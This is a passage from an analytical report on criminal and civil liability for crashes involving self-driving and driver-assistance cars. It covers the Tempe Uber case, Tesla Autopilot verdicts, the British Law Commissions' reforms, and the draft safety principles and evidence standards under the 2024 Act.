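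Vasquez told the NTSB in April 2018 that her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone was on the passenger seat, but four years later her lawyers said both phones were elsewhere. They also claimed that the detective's mistakes had tainted the NTSB's report. The NTSB relied on streaming records that the police had obtained, but its investigators analysed for themselves where Vasquez was looking. A mistake about the phone would not change their finding that her eyes were off the road for five of the last six seconds.

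If she was reading messages from headquarters instead of watching a talent show, she was doing a badly designed job rather than abandoning it, and much of the blame would move to Uber. Uber had also forbidden safety drivers to use phones at the wheel, so requiring them to monitor Slack would have contradicted its own policy. A trial could have settled which she was doing, since the colour of the phone case should have been visible at times in the video.

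### The guilty plea

On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her offence was an "undesignated" felony, which a court can reduce to a misdemeanour if the offender completes probation. The amended version of the Maricopa County Superior Court's *Probation Sentencing Order* (2023), dated 22 September, classes the offence as non-dangerous.

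The change of charge affected what she admitted. Under Arizona's criminal code, negligent homicide means causing a death by failing to notice a serious risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, whether or not harm follows. Recklessness is the more serious state of mind because the person knows of the risk and takes it anyway. But a prosecutor who charges endangerment does not have to prove who or what caused a death, and Uber's conduct would have mattered most on that question.

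At the hearing the prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Vasquez's lawyer, Albert Morrison, asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He argued that Uber had failed to take obvious steps, above all sending a second employee with her, and that "it was not a question of if but when it was going to happen". 12News reported him saying that everybody bore some responsibility, including the state government, Uber, Vasquez and Herzberg.

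### The moral crumple zone

Before prosecutors had charged anybody, Elish (2019) used the Tempe crash in *Moral Crumple Zones* to illustrate a pattern she saw in older disasters. A car's crumple zone collapses in a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest person working with it can protect the technology's reputation in a similar way, by taking the moral and legal blame despite having had only limited control.

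Her examples come from nuclear power and aviation. In 1979, control room staff at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and part of its core melted. They had no instrument that directly showed the cooling water level, and the reading they relied on was wrong. Early headlines blamed human error. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover from it. All 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

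Elish accepts that the people in these cases made serious mistakes, but she objects to accounts that stop there. She traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a set time to take over, so if the handover then goes badly, the pilot is the only component that can have failed. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. In that case the blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and the story reached the press only after months of inquiry.

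The Tempe case fits much of this. Within days of the crash, the police chief discussed possible charges against Vasquez, the safety driver, long before anybody outside Uber understood the software. Uber had designed the braking rule to do nothing for a second, and it worked as designed. Vasquez could not see that the software kept reclassifying Herzberg, and managers had decided that she would work alone.

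The fit is much worse on the question of control. Vasquez could switch the system off by touching the wheel or the brake, and everything she needed to know was visible through the windscreen. The operators at Three Mile Island were misled by instruments they were watching, whereas Vasquez was not watching the road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive person in her seat would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. If that is right, some of the blame is rightly hers.

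One can hold that Vasquez would have prevented the crash that evening by watching the road, and also that a company should not design a job that relies on someone watching it faithfully through dozens of uneventful loops. The NTSB's report is therefore not quite contradictory in explaining how badly people supervise self-driving cars while naming Vasquez as the cause, as Visual Expert, a website on human perception, argues it is.

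There is good evidence for the second. In 2013 Google let employees commute in its self-driving prototypes and told them to watch the road. Employees typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and fell asleep, and Google ended the experiment within weeks. At Uber, a Pittsburgh safety driver named Adam Caplinger took a photograph with his phone on the first day he worked alone. He reported himself, and the video then showed him typing while the car was moving, which he did not remember. Uber fired Flavio Beltran, who had designed the poster warning his colleagues against phones, for a similar offence. Both men told Wired that they would not have done it with another person in the car.

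Beltran nevertheless rejected any comparison with Vasquez, whose conduct he thought was far worse than a lapse. She had been looking down for about a third of the drive, which is hard to explain entirely by mind-wandering.

The moral crumple zone is therefore a weak defence of Vasquez but a stronger criticism of how the authorities treated Uber. Her guilt did not reduce the company's, because a criminal court does not divide a fixed amount of blame. But no court heard evidence about the company's part. The civil claims ended in private payments, Polk gave no reasons for her decision, and Vasquez's plea prevented a trial at which the defence would have put Uber's management in front of a jury. The NTSB examined Uber's conduct in detail, but it has no power to punish anyone.

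### Fatal crashes with driver assistance

Most of the other well-known cases involve Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. The person in the driver's seat is legally the driver, usually owns the car, and has not been hired to test it. That makes it easier to blame the driver than it was in Tempe, although one jury has also found Tesla partly at fault.

Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, when his Model S drove into the side of a lorry crossing the road. The NTSB included his inattention and overreliance on the automation in the probable cause. It also blamed the lorry driver for not giving way and criticised a design that let Brown ignore the road for long periods. Afterwards it asked six manufacturers to find better ways of sensing whether a driver is paying attention.

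Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018, five days after Herzberg. His Tesla Model X was on Autopilot when it steered out of its lane and into a barrier. The NTSB blamed the limits of Autopilot's steering and Huang's distraction, probably by a game on his phone. It again found that Tesla had done too little to check that its drivers were watching the road. Huang's family sued, and Tesla settled on undisclosed terms in April 2024, just before the trial was due to start.

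Brown and Huang died in their crashes, so neither could be prosecuted. In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in Gardena, a suburb of Los Angeles, and hit another car, killing two people. The Tesla's driver survived, and California prosecutors charged him with vehicular manslaughter. NHPR describes this as probably the first felony case against a motorist using a partly automated system. He pleaded no contest and received probation in 2023. Vasquez also received probation that year. Both defendants had relied on an automated system that failed, although he was a private motorist and Vasquez was at work.

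A Florida case is the only one of these in which a jury has assigned percentages of fault. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and struck a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee, whose foot was on the accelerator, was solely to blame. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault and McGee 67%.

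The jury found the distracted driver twice as responsible for the crash as Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, against Tesla alone. The $243 million total therefore does not measure Tesla's share of the fault.

Tesla appealed, and on 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting it, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report based on the American car site Electrek. They asked the appeal court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which they say is the cap under Florida law. If the court applies the cap to Tesla's own share of the compensation, the punitive award will fall to about $129 million and the total to about $172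 million. The states also argued that very large punitive awards discourage useful innovation.

A bill in the Florida Senate would have restricted the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, including by limiting when courts could award punitive damages against them. It stalled in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it. If it had been law in 2019, the Benavides family might have found it much harder to win punitive damages on top of their compensation.

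### Cars with nobody in the driving seat

Vasquez was in the test car to catch its self-driving system's mistakes, but driverless taxis have no one in that role. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, killing a person in one of them. Another was an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Google's sister company. Police arrested the speeding driver, a fairly straightforward decision because the robotaxi had been stationary.

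A death caused by a robotaxi's own driving would be much harder to prosecute. In 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. She survived, and the penalties that followed were largely about what Cruise had told regulators. If she had died, prosecutors would have had no safety driver like Vasquez to charge. They would have needed to show that the company, or a particular manager or remote worker, had committed a crime. In Uber's case, Polk found no basis for charging the company.

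## What British law reformers proposed and what they took from the crashes

The Lord Chancellor approved the British review of self-driving law in December 2017, three months before the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, so her death did not prompt it. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission started work in March 2018, the month she died. Ministers asked them who should count as the driver and how to divide responsibility when a person and an automated driving system share control, but not whether self-driving vehicles were a good idea. The Commissions published consultation papers in November 2018, October 2019 and December 2020, received 404 written responses, held more than 350 meetings and reported in January 2022.

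### The first proposal

The first paper, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2018), contained the core of the present scheme. The person in the driving seat would become a user-in-charge while the self-driving system was on, provided the government had listed the car as able to drive itself. They would have much the same immunity as the 2024 Act later gave, but would still need a licence and have to stay sober, because they might have to drive later in the journey.

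A company would vouch for each system and answer to a regulator, which could issue improvement notices, impose fines, or suspend or withdraw approval. The Commissions borrowed the idea of having a company vouch for each system from Australia's National Transport Commission. They suggested modelling the penalties on those of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms.

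They used speeding to show how this would work. A camera catches a car doing 37 mph in a 30 mph zone, and the registered keeper tells the police that the car was driving itself. The police then find out why it was speeding. The highway authority may have failed to tell the software company about a new limit, or the keeper may have neglected an update, in which case the police could prosecute the keeper. The case would go to the regulator and the company only if the software itself seemed to be at fault. Respondents widely supported this approach.

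The Commissions considered leaving the person in the driving seat criminally liable. This might discourage people from using cars with poor safety records, and those fined could perhaps pass their fines on to the company. The Commissions rejected the idea because a conviction publicly condemns someone as well as costing them money, and the person in the seat would have done nothing to deserve that condemnation.

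They also provisionally rejected a halfway role that SAE International had defined for Level 3 cars. SAE's "fallback-ready user" must not only take over when the car asks but also notice obvious failures, such as broken suspension. The Commissions had three objections:

- Nobody could list in advance everything such a person would have to notice.
- The person might have only seconds to work out what was happening, including the meaning of road signs the car had already passed.
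- The car could not make itself safe if the person failed to act.

The law reformers wanted the new role of user-in-charge only for cars that could stop safely on their own. The user-in-charge would take over at planned points, such as a motorway exit, or after the car had stopped, but never in an emergency while the car was moving.

Industry was divided on Level 3. The Association of British Insurers said its members would be reluctant to insure such cars and wanted only Level 4 cars to count as automated. Ford, Volvo and Waymo planned to skip Level 3, while Audi was going ahead with it under a new German law.

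The Commissions wanted every self-driving car to have a user-in-charge unless a regulator had approved it to run without one. The lawyer Bevan (2019), in *Law Commission Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, wanted the user-in-charge to be the exception instead. The Commissions worried that routes and weather can change, and that a car that has stopped itself on a busy trunk road still obstructs traffic. They kept their default in the final report.

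### What the crashes contributed

In their first paper, the Commissions discussed who should investigate crashes. Britain had branches that investigated air, marine and rail accidents without assigning blame, but no equivalent for roads. After road deaths, the police mainly tried to establish whether somebody had committed an offence, and coroners established how the person died. The Commissions described the NTSB as a possible model and used its Tempe investigation, which it opened the day after the crash, to support separating the investigation of causes from the criminal investigation.

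Successive British governments had resisted a roads branch, arguing that the police already had the expertise and could close motorways and reach a scene quickly. There were also far more road crashes to investigate. In the year to September 2017, 1,720 people died on the roads of Great Britain, whereas no passenger had died in a train collision since 2007. The Commissions offered two options, a branch like the NTSB for high-profile crashes or specialist help for the police. In 2022 they favoured an independent investigator for serious, complex and high-profile collisions, and the 2024 Act provides for inspectors to do that work. This is the clearest documented link between Tempe and British law, but it is modest, because the paper also cited Sweden's investigators, and the aviation, marine and rail branches would have suggested the same idea without Herzberg's death.

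Joshua Brown's fatal Tesla crash near Williston in 2016 bears more directly on responsibility. The Commissions cited the NTSB's finding of overreliance to support their claim that people who have used a machine for a while without trouble come to trust it, even after a warning. An appendix on human behaviour also cites the crash as an example of automation complacency.

In a similar case in England, a driver moved into the passenger seat on a motorway and left his Tesla's Autopilot to drive at 40 mph. He pleaded guilty to dangerous driving in April 2018, and the court banned him from driving for 18 months and ordered 100 hours of community service. He called himself "the unlucky one who got caught".

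Most of the Commissions' evidence on attention came from aviation and experiments, and the Williston crash illustrated a conclusion that this research already supported. People find it harder to watch a task passively than to perform it, and harder still when they do not know what they are watching for. Training helps only partly. Too many false alarms make people stop trusting the machine, and they may then ignore a real warning.

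Two other passages in the same paper resemble the Tempe case, but neither clearly draws on it. In one, the Commissions listed wrongs that a developer might commit, including "disabling safety critical features to increase profits". Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic braking, but the Commissions named no company there, and Uber gave technical reasons for its decision. In the other, they recorded the trade union Unite's fear that blame would fall on junior people. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but Unite was worried about software engineers and coders, not safety drivers.

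The Commissions also left the Tempe crash out of their account of road tests with a safety driver, where it was most relevant. A safety driver had failed to prevent that death eight months earlier. The account explained that the government had concluded in 2015 that such tests were already legal, provided that a test driver was present and took responsibility for safety. The government's code of practice recommended training and rules on working hours, but compliance was voluntary. The Commissions were concentrating on vehicles that need no human driver for at least part of a journey, and a test car with a safety driver was not yet one of those.

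The idea that companies need a good safety culture is harder to trace to the crashes. When the first paper came out, the NTSB had published only preliminary findings on Tempe. It criticised Uber's safety culture in November 2019, after the second paper and a year before the third. A four-page overview of the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's final report, *Automated Vehicles*, gives the aim as a "no-blame safety culture that learns from mistakes", but names no crash. The Commissions may have had Uber in mind, but the phrase could equally describe the aviation model they had admired since 2018.

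### Companies, managers and transition demands

In the second paper, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission considered passenger services, where there may be nobody on board who can drive. This led to the idea of a licensed operator, whose staff would respond when a car reported a problem, broke down or had a collision, but would not constantly watch the road through its cameras. The Commissions acknowledged that remote staff could also grow bored and inattentive, and wanted operators to show how they would deal with this before receiving a licence.

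The third paper had a chapter on offences by companies and their senior managers. The Commissions had asked in 2018 whether the existing law left a gap. Corporate manslaughter applies only when somebody dies, and prosecutors find it easier to prove against small firms, whose directors take part in daily decisions, than against multinationals. One option was a general duty of safety, as Australia was considering. Another was an offence of failing to prevent harm, like the one in the Bribery Act 2010, which requires a company to prove that it had adequate procedures.

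The final report proposed a narrower offence, which companies would commit by giving regulators false safety information or withholding safety information from them. The offence would be more serious if someone died or was seriously injured as a result. A senior person would have to vouch for the information and could be prosecuted. The Commissions reasoned that regulators would depend heavily on what companies told them, and that regulatory penalties were a better way to handle ordinary driving errors. A badly managed company that was honest with its regulator would therefore face penalties but would not commit the new offence.

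The third paper also changed what the user-in-charge might have to do. The Urban Transport Group's *UTG response to Law Commission consultation* reproduces the proposal, under which the user-in-charge would not have to monitor the road or the car, but could have to answer a transition demand. The demand would have to stop any film or game on the screen, alert the person by sight, sound and touch, and allow enough time to understand the situation.

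In 2018 the Commissions had called monitoring the road versus being "receptive" to a request a fine and problematic distinction, but now they relied on it. They had dealt with two of their three earlier objections, since the person would have to respond only to the demand itself, and the car would have to reduce the danger if nobody took over. They expected it at least to come to a controlled stop in its lane. Their remaining objection, about time, was only partly answered. The final report said that reviews suggested ten seconds might be enough, but that there was no clear evidence yet.

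### The report of January 2022

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission wrote in the summary of their final report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), that respondents strongly wanted a "clear bright line" between systems that need the user's attention and systems that do not. The Commissions based the line on how hard it is to watch passively, which they called the problem of passivity, and concluded that the law should not hold inattentive users accountable for failing to notice problems.

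The Commissions then turned down several proposals that would have given the user-in-charge more to watch for.

| Proposal | What the person would have to respond to | Why the Commissions rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| SAE International | Evident failures, such as a tyre blowout | Even drivers who are paying full attention often fail to deal with a blowout |
| German law | "Obvious circumstances" | It asks too much of somebody who has been told not to pay attention |
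| French law | Emergency vehicles | The person may be deaf or listening to loud music |
| The Commissions' own suggestion in 2018 | A risk of serious injury that the person actually knows about | It could blur who is responsible and encourage dangerous interventions |

An automated driving system would have to cope with such events itself, make a transition demand or stop safely. The only exceptions would be very unlikely events, such as a meteor strike.

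A user-in-charge who ignored a transition demand would lose the immunity and become responsible for the driving when the time to respond ran out, and could be guilty of an offence if the car stopped in a motorway lane. The Commissions also recommended that users-in-charge not be allowed to sleep.

The Commissions recommended a defence for a user-in-charge who takes over in a bad situation and then drives as well as a competent and careful driver could. It would apply, for example, if a car turned the wrong way into a one-way street and the user-in-charge took the wheel but could not avoid a collision. In 2018 the Commissions had suggested a different approach, taken from a draft American law, which would have treated the car as still driving itself until the danger had passed.

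Respondents disagreed most about how safe the vehicles should be. Some wanted to allow cars only slightly safer than human drivers, while others thought the public would demand much safer ones. Groups representing pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and horse riders insisted that no existing road users should face greater risks than before, even if total casualties fell. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research objected to including old cars in the comparison and wanted the benchmark to be vehicles with modern driver assistance. The Commissions left the decision to ministers, but said the vehicles should at least cause fewer deaths and injuries than human drivers.

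The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, also responded. McCormick (2022), who co-wrote its latest response, described the reform in *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report* as a shift from the human driver to new systems of safety assurance.

The Commissions could only recommend reforms. In the Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*, the transport minister Trudy Harrison said she looked forward to considering the proposals but did not accept any of them. The bill that reached the House of Lords in November 2023 kept their main structure, including the three new legal roles, although Parliament chose the careful and competent driver as the minimum standard of safety. The Act fits the Commissions' argument about passivity, but it does not give Parliament's reasons, so this does not prove that Tempe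 or Williston influenced Parliament.

### A bright line or a sliding scale

The alternative to a bright line is to divide blame according to how much the human and the machine were each doing. Civil courts already do something like this. A Florida jury found Tesla 33% at fault and the driver 67%, and it could use a sliding scale because it was dividing damages after the crash.

A sliding scale suits criminal law much less well, because a person in the driving seat needs to know before the journey whether they may read a book. If the answer depends on how capable the car is and how obvious the danger was, they won't know until a jury decides. German law comes close to a sliding scale, because a driver may look away from the road but must remain ready to notice obvious circumstances. German legislators suggested that these might include snow or an important road sign. It is less clear whether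 they would include a car that starts veering between lanes.

One objection to the bright line is that it covers a person who sees the danger and does nothing. The Commissions imagined a car edging through a crowd that has not detected somebody lying in its path. Bystanders are shouting, and the user-in-charge understands why but does not brake. This person is sober, qualified and within reach of the controls, and it seems wrong that they should commit no offence. In 2018 the Commissions thought the question of whether to make this an offence was finely balanced.

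The Commissions worried that courts would start asking what the person should have known instead of what they knew. That would bring back the duty to pay attention that the reform was meant to remove. Developers might also rely on the human to catch rare failures, and startled people might grab the wheel and make things worse. These are good reasons not to punish inattention, but weaker reasons to excuse somebody who certainly knew of the danger. Juries already decide what defendants knew in other cases of recklessness. The Commissions accepted occasional unjust acquittals in exchange for a rule that everybody could understand.

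The bright line is harder to defend where it leaves the human as the driver. The research on passivity applies at least as strongly to a person supervising a very good driver-assistance system or a prototype robotaxi as to a person in a car that has passed a legal test, because the law still expects the supervisor to notice the rare failure. If people cannot be relied on to watch a machine that usually works, it is odd to excuse the person in the car that passed the test completely and hold a supervisor like Vasquez fully responsible.

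The Commissions wrote in 2018 that people would blame the driver for each crash involving driver assistance, and that only statistics might reveal a wider problem in how people and these systems work together. They asked whether a regulator should collect those statistics. They also recommended making it an offence to market driver assistance in a way that might convince drivers they do not need to watch the road.

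But when a car is unsafe without supervision, partly excusing the person who should supervise it would weaken one of their reasons to do so. Drivers also need a simple answer to whether they must watch the road, and in these cars they must.

But this reply only justifies keeping the human responsible. The law could treat a safety driver as the driver and still make the company answer to a regulator for long solo shifts, unchecked video or a missing second person. The Commissions attached most of their new company duties to authorised vehicles, which by definition need no supervision. That left companies that rely on human supervision with fewer new duties than companies whose vehicles don't need it.

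## The safety standard a self-driving vehicle must meet

Letting the person in the driving seat read a book makes sense only if the car has first passed a demanding test. Under the 2024 Act, the Secretary of State for Transport will decide which vehicles pass, guided by the statement of safety principles. As of December 2026, the test is enacted but not in force, the statement is still a draft, and a United Nations regulation that will supply most of the technical requirements has not taken effect.

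### From type approval to yearly monitoring

Type approval, the first stage, already applies to ordinary cars. Before a manufacturer can put a new model on the market in Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency checks that the vehicle, its systems and its components meet safety, security and environmental rules, most of them international. The only UN regulation in force for cars that drive themselves covers automated lane keeping systems, which work on motorways at up to 70 mph. According to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence*, no car with such a system had approval for use on British roads in mid-2025.

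UK Parliament defined the two main words of the self-driving test loosely. A vehicle travels "safely" if it does so "to an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Neither definition contains a number or demands perfection. When judging safety, the Secretary of State must have "particular regard" to the statement of safety principles. This gives the principles a lot of weight but probably lets ministers depart from them for a good reason.

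If the vehicle passes, the Secretary of State may authorise a single car or a whole type. The authorisation must list each self-driving feature, how it switches on and off, whether it needs a user-in-charge, and the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle passes the test. Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity of good repute and sound finances. The authorisation takes effect when it appears in a public register.

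Ministers can later change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. A single traffic infraction gives them grounds to do so, and they can suspend on suspicion while they investigate. The regulator will look at individual collisions and at patterns across a fleet. It expects to use "lagging" measures, such as injuries, and "leading" ones, such as near misses, which may reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. Section 38 also requires a yearly public report on the overall performance of authorised vehicles, including against the Statement of Safety Principles. A small company's dangerous model could go unnoticed in a national total, so the report will be much more useful if the Department breaks the figures down by company.

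### The two statutory aims

Ministers must write the principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and road safety in Great Britain should be better than it would be without these vehicles.

A fleet could achieve either aim without the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human drivers cause an average of five deaths per billion miles and careful and competent drivers cause three. A fleet that caused four would save lives if it replaced ordinary driving mile for mile, but it would miss the first aim. A fleet that caused three would meet the first aim, and it would save 20 lives by replacing 10 billion miles of ordinary driving. But if people also switched to it from trains, adding another 10 billion miles of traffic, the extra driving would cause 30 deaths. Road deaths would then rise by ten overall, even though the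 fleet still met the first aim.

The second aim therefore depends on things a manufacturer cannot control, such as who stops taking the bus and how other drivers react. Ministers could hardly judge a single application against it, and will have to use the yearly reports to see whether it is being met.

In the consultation paper that accompanied the June 2026 draft, the Department for Transport argued that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet as a whole will be as safe as such drivers, and the roads will therefore be safer overall. Both steps are plausible but uncertain. Human drivers make different mistakes, whereas every car running the same software may make the same mistake in the same situation.

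### How high to set the bar

The Law Commissions consulted on three possible standards. The least demanding was to be safer overall than the average human driver. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a car without much driving skill could beat it because it is never impaired or distracted. The second standard was a competent and careful human driver, which is harder to match because it excludes those people. The third was a human driver who does not cause a "fault accident", meaning a collision for which that driver is to blame. Read literally, this standard would be very strict about the car's own mistakes, but it would not cover collisions that were somebody else's fault and that a defensive driver would have avoided.

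Respondents disagreed about which standard to choose, and the Commissions left the decision to ministers, who proposed the competent and careful driver standard in August 2022. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024) reports that, of the 66 replies officials could assess, 56% supported the proposal, 39% opposed it and 5% were neutral. Officials drew these figures from written comments, so they are only a rough guide to opinion. Among organisations, 73% were in favour, which implies that only about a third of individuals were.

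None of the opponents thought the standard too strict. Some wanted a higher one, and others took "careful and competent" to mean something weaker than the government intended. The phrase is easy to misread because it comes from the law on careless and dangerous driving, where courts apply it to one person's conduct after the event. The Department has since tried to clarify it. A careful driver is sober, pays attention, follows the rules and drives cautiously. A competent driver can also anticipate what other people will do, cope with unfamiliar situations and control the car in bad conditions.

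The argument over a higher standard resumed in 2025, when the Department for Transport received 80 responses to its call for evidence. Supporters of a higher standard said that "careful and competent" was not a high standard even for humans, and that choosing it amounted to accepting the present number of deaths. They pointed out that automated systems do not get distracted and can often detect more than a person can. They also compared self-driving cars with trains and aircraft, which face stricter scrutiny, and expected the public to forgive machines less readily than people. A survey by the research organisation DG Cities supports this last point, finding that raising the standard above careful and competent drivers could significantly increase support for the vehicles.

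The complaint that the careful and competent standard accepts the present level of road deaths is the weakest of these, because many deaths involve drivers who fell below that standard. If every driver always met it, far fewer people would die.

Opponents of a higher standard, many of them from industry, replied that nobody had defined one or shown how to measure it. They said it would raise costs, discourage investment and depart from the international rules. One respondent feared that very cautious cars would annoy other drivers. The Department accepted most of this and added that delay would postpone the safety benefits.

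The argument that delaying self-driving vehicles leads to avoidable deaths is weaker for the early years, when fleets would be small. A hundred robotaxis each driving 50,000 miles a year would cover a total of 5 million miles. At Britain's average death rate, human drivers would cause about 0.03 deaths over that distance, so authorising such a fleet a year earlier would directly prevent almost no deaths, however well it drove. Delay matters only if it also holds up the much larger fleets that might follow.

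The objection about measurement is stronger, but it also applies to the standard the Department chose. The Department acknowledged that many of the behaviours respondents suggested for a higher standard were the same ones they suggested for careful and competent driving. In six workshops run for the Department, participants gave the careful and competent benchmark moderate support, and more once they understood that it was above average, though some suggested the advanced driving test instead. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a benchmark based on a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Either the advanced test or the Dutch benchmark would give companies a more specific target.

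### The ten draft principles

The draft statement describes good driving but sets no target for results. Principles 1 to 4 cover the driving itself, and 5, 7 and 8 cover dealing with other people. Principle 6 covers the overall effect on safety, and 9 and 10 cover the limits of the vehicle and the place where it drives.

Such principles would not have applied to the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg, because a car with a safety driver cannot pass the self-driving test. The last column below covers a hypothetical case in which Uber had sought authorisation for its software as it was in March 2018.

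| Draft principle | What it includes | The Tempe car |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code | Speed limits, signs, roadworks | Unclear: it kept to the speed limit, but Arizona also required due care towards pedestrians |
| 2. Maintain control at all times | Smooth, safe and stable driving, even when something unexpected happens | Probably failed, because it held back its brakes in an emergency |
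| 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards | Timely action to avoid or reduce harm | Failed |
| 4. Adapt to road and weather conditions | Keeping safe margins | No sign of failure |
| 5. Behave predictably | Signalling intentions clearly | No sign of failure |
| 7. Interact safely with all road users | Particular consideration for those most at risk | Failed |
| 8. Interact safely with emergency services | Following their instructions | The crash gives no evidence |
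| 6. Improve road safety for all | Minimising risk, and reducing harm when something goes wrong | Failed, because it did not brake hard to soften the impact |
| 9. Operate only within design limits | Recognising those limits and having a plan for reaching them | Failed, because its only real plan was a safety driver whom it warned too late |
| 10. Suit the territory | Comparisons based on local roads and drivers | Would have failed in Britain |

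Uber's software made no allowance for people who crossed the road away from a crossing. Compared with Arizona, this failure under principle 10 would have been worse in Great Britain, because pedestrians there may lawfully cross almost any road wherever they like.

An examiner might not have found these faults in advance. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe loop about 50,000 times, and a test with an ordinary pedestrian on a crossing might have gone well. Exposing the problem required a test with a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crossing. Judging vehicles by their behaviour therefore works only if examiners choose the right situations to test. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs driving tests, is developing such an assessment with the Vehicle Certification Agency. They have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, initially to assess applications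 to run commercial pilots.

In 2025, 85% of respondents supported a principle of equality and fairness, and many said that every group of road users should benefit. Principle 6 is headed "for all", but its text requires only that vehicles avoid a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group". That wording might allow a small extra risk to motorcyclists, although the Department wrote in the same paper that better safety overall should not come at any group's expense. The Department could resolve the conflict by deleting "disproportionate".

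Principle 10 raises the standard more than its wording about "territory" suggests. A company that compares its vehicle with human drivers must use data that represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, so it will not be enough to outperform an average that includes drunk drivers.

The Department left several matters out of the ten principles. It thinks other parts of the scheme can deal better with cyber resilience and with explainability, meaning whether anyone can establish why the software did what it did. It also leaves seat belts, software updates and cooperation with investigators to other rules. The most important omission is the handover to a user-in-charge, because a car could satisfy all ten principles and still hand back control badly. Section 7 of the Act requires separate rules on handovers.

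In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), ITS UK, an industry body for transport technology, supported the draft as a foundation. By early December, the government did not appear to have responded to the consultation.

### Why the draft has no numerical target

Some people wanted a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department refused for several reasons. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results soon. Local comparisons are unreliable because some roads are more dangerous than others and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions. Most importantly, casualty figures are available only after the vehicles are on the road, too late to help a minister decide whether to allow them.

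A short calculation shows how many miles a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate that it meets such a target. Suppose its true death rate is *r* per mile and deaths happen independently. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then e^(−*rn*). Statisticians usually reject a value of *r* if it would make a death-free record less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−*rn*) to 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3.0. So after *n* miles without a death, one can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

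In 2022, 1,711 people died on the roads of Great Britain and vehicles covered roughly 325 billion miles, or about 5.3 deaths per billion miles. Dividing three by that rate gives about 570 million miles. The death rate has since fallen to a little under five per billion miles, which raises the result to just over 600 million miles. The other rows below also use the 2022 rate.

| What a fleet wants to show with 95% confidence | Miles needed |
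|---|---|
| No more deaths per mile than average, after no deaths | 570 million |
| The same, after one death | 900 million |
| Half the average death rate or less, after no deaths | 1.1 billion |
| No more deaths and serious injuries per mile than average, after none of either | 33 million |

A hundred robotaxis that together drive 5 million miles a year would need more than a century to reach the first figure. Uber's 50,000 laps in Tempe came to about 560,000 miles, a thousandth of that figure.

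Even these figures make the method look better than it is. The national average includes motorways, where driving is safest per mile, so a city fleet needs to be compared with city driving. A major software update arguably restarts the count. Somebody also has to decide which deaths to include. A count of all fatal crashes would include one in San Francisco in which a speeding driver hit a stationary Waymo robotaxi, even though Waymo's car did not cause it.

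The Department is therefore right that a death rate cannot decide an application. The draft also sets no figure for the yearly monitoring, and the Department's case for that is weaker. A thousand cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would cover 50 million miles, enough to compare their combined rate of deaths and serious injuries with the human average fairly quickly. Ministers could add a figure for that combined rate to a later version of the statement, since the Act allows them to revise it.

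### Safety records of American robotaxis

Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, supplies most of the real-world evidence. The Department cites a peer-reviewed study by the company's researchers of 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers on similar streets in the same cities, the study reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. It also reported 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 82% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. Waymo's later tally, to September 2025, covered 127 million miles and showed about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

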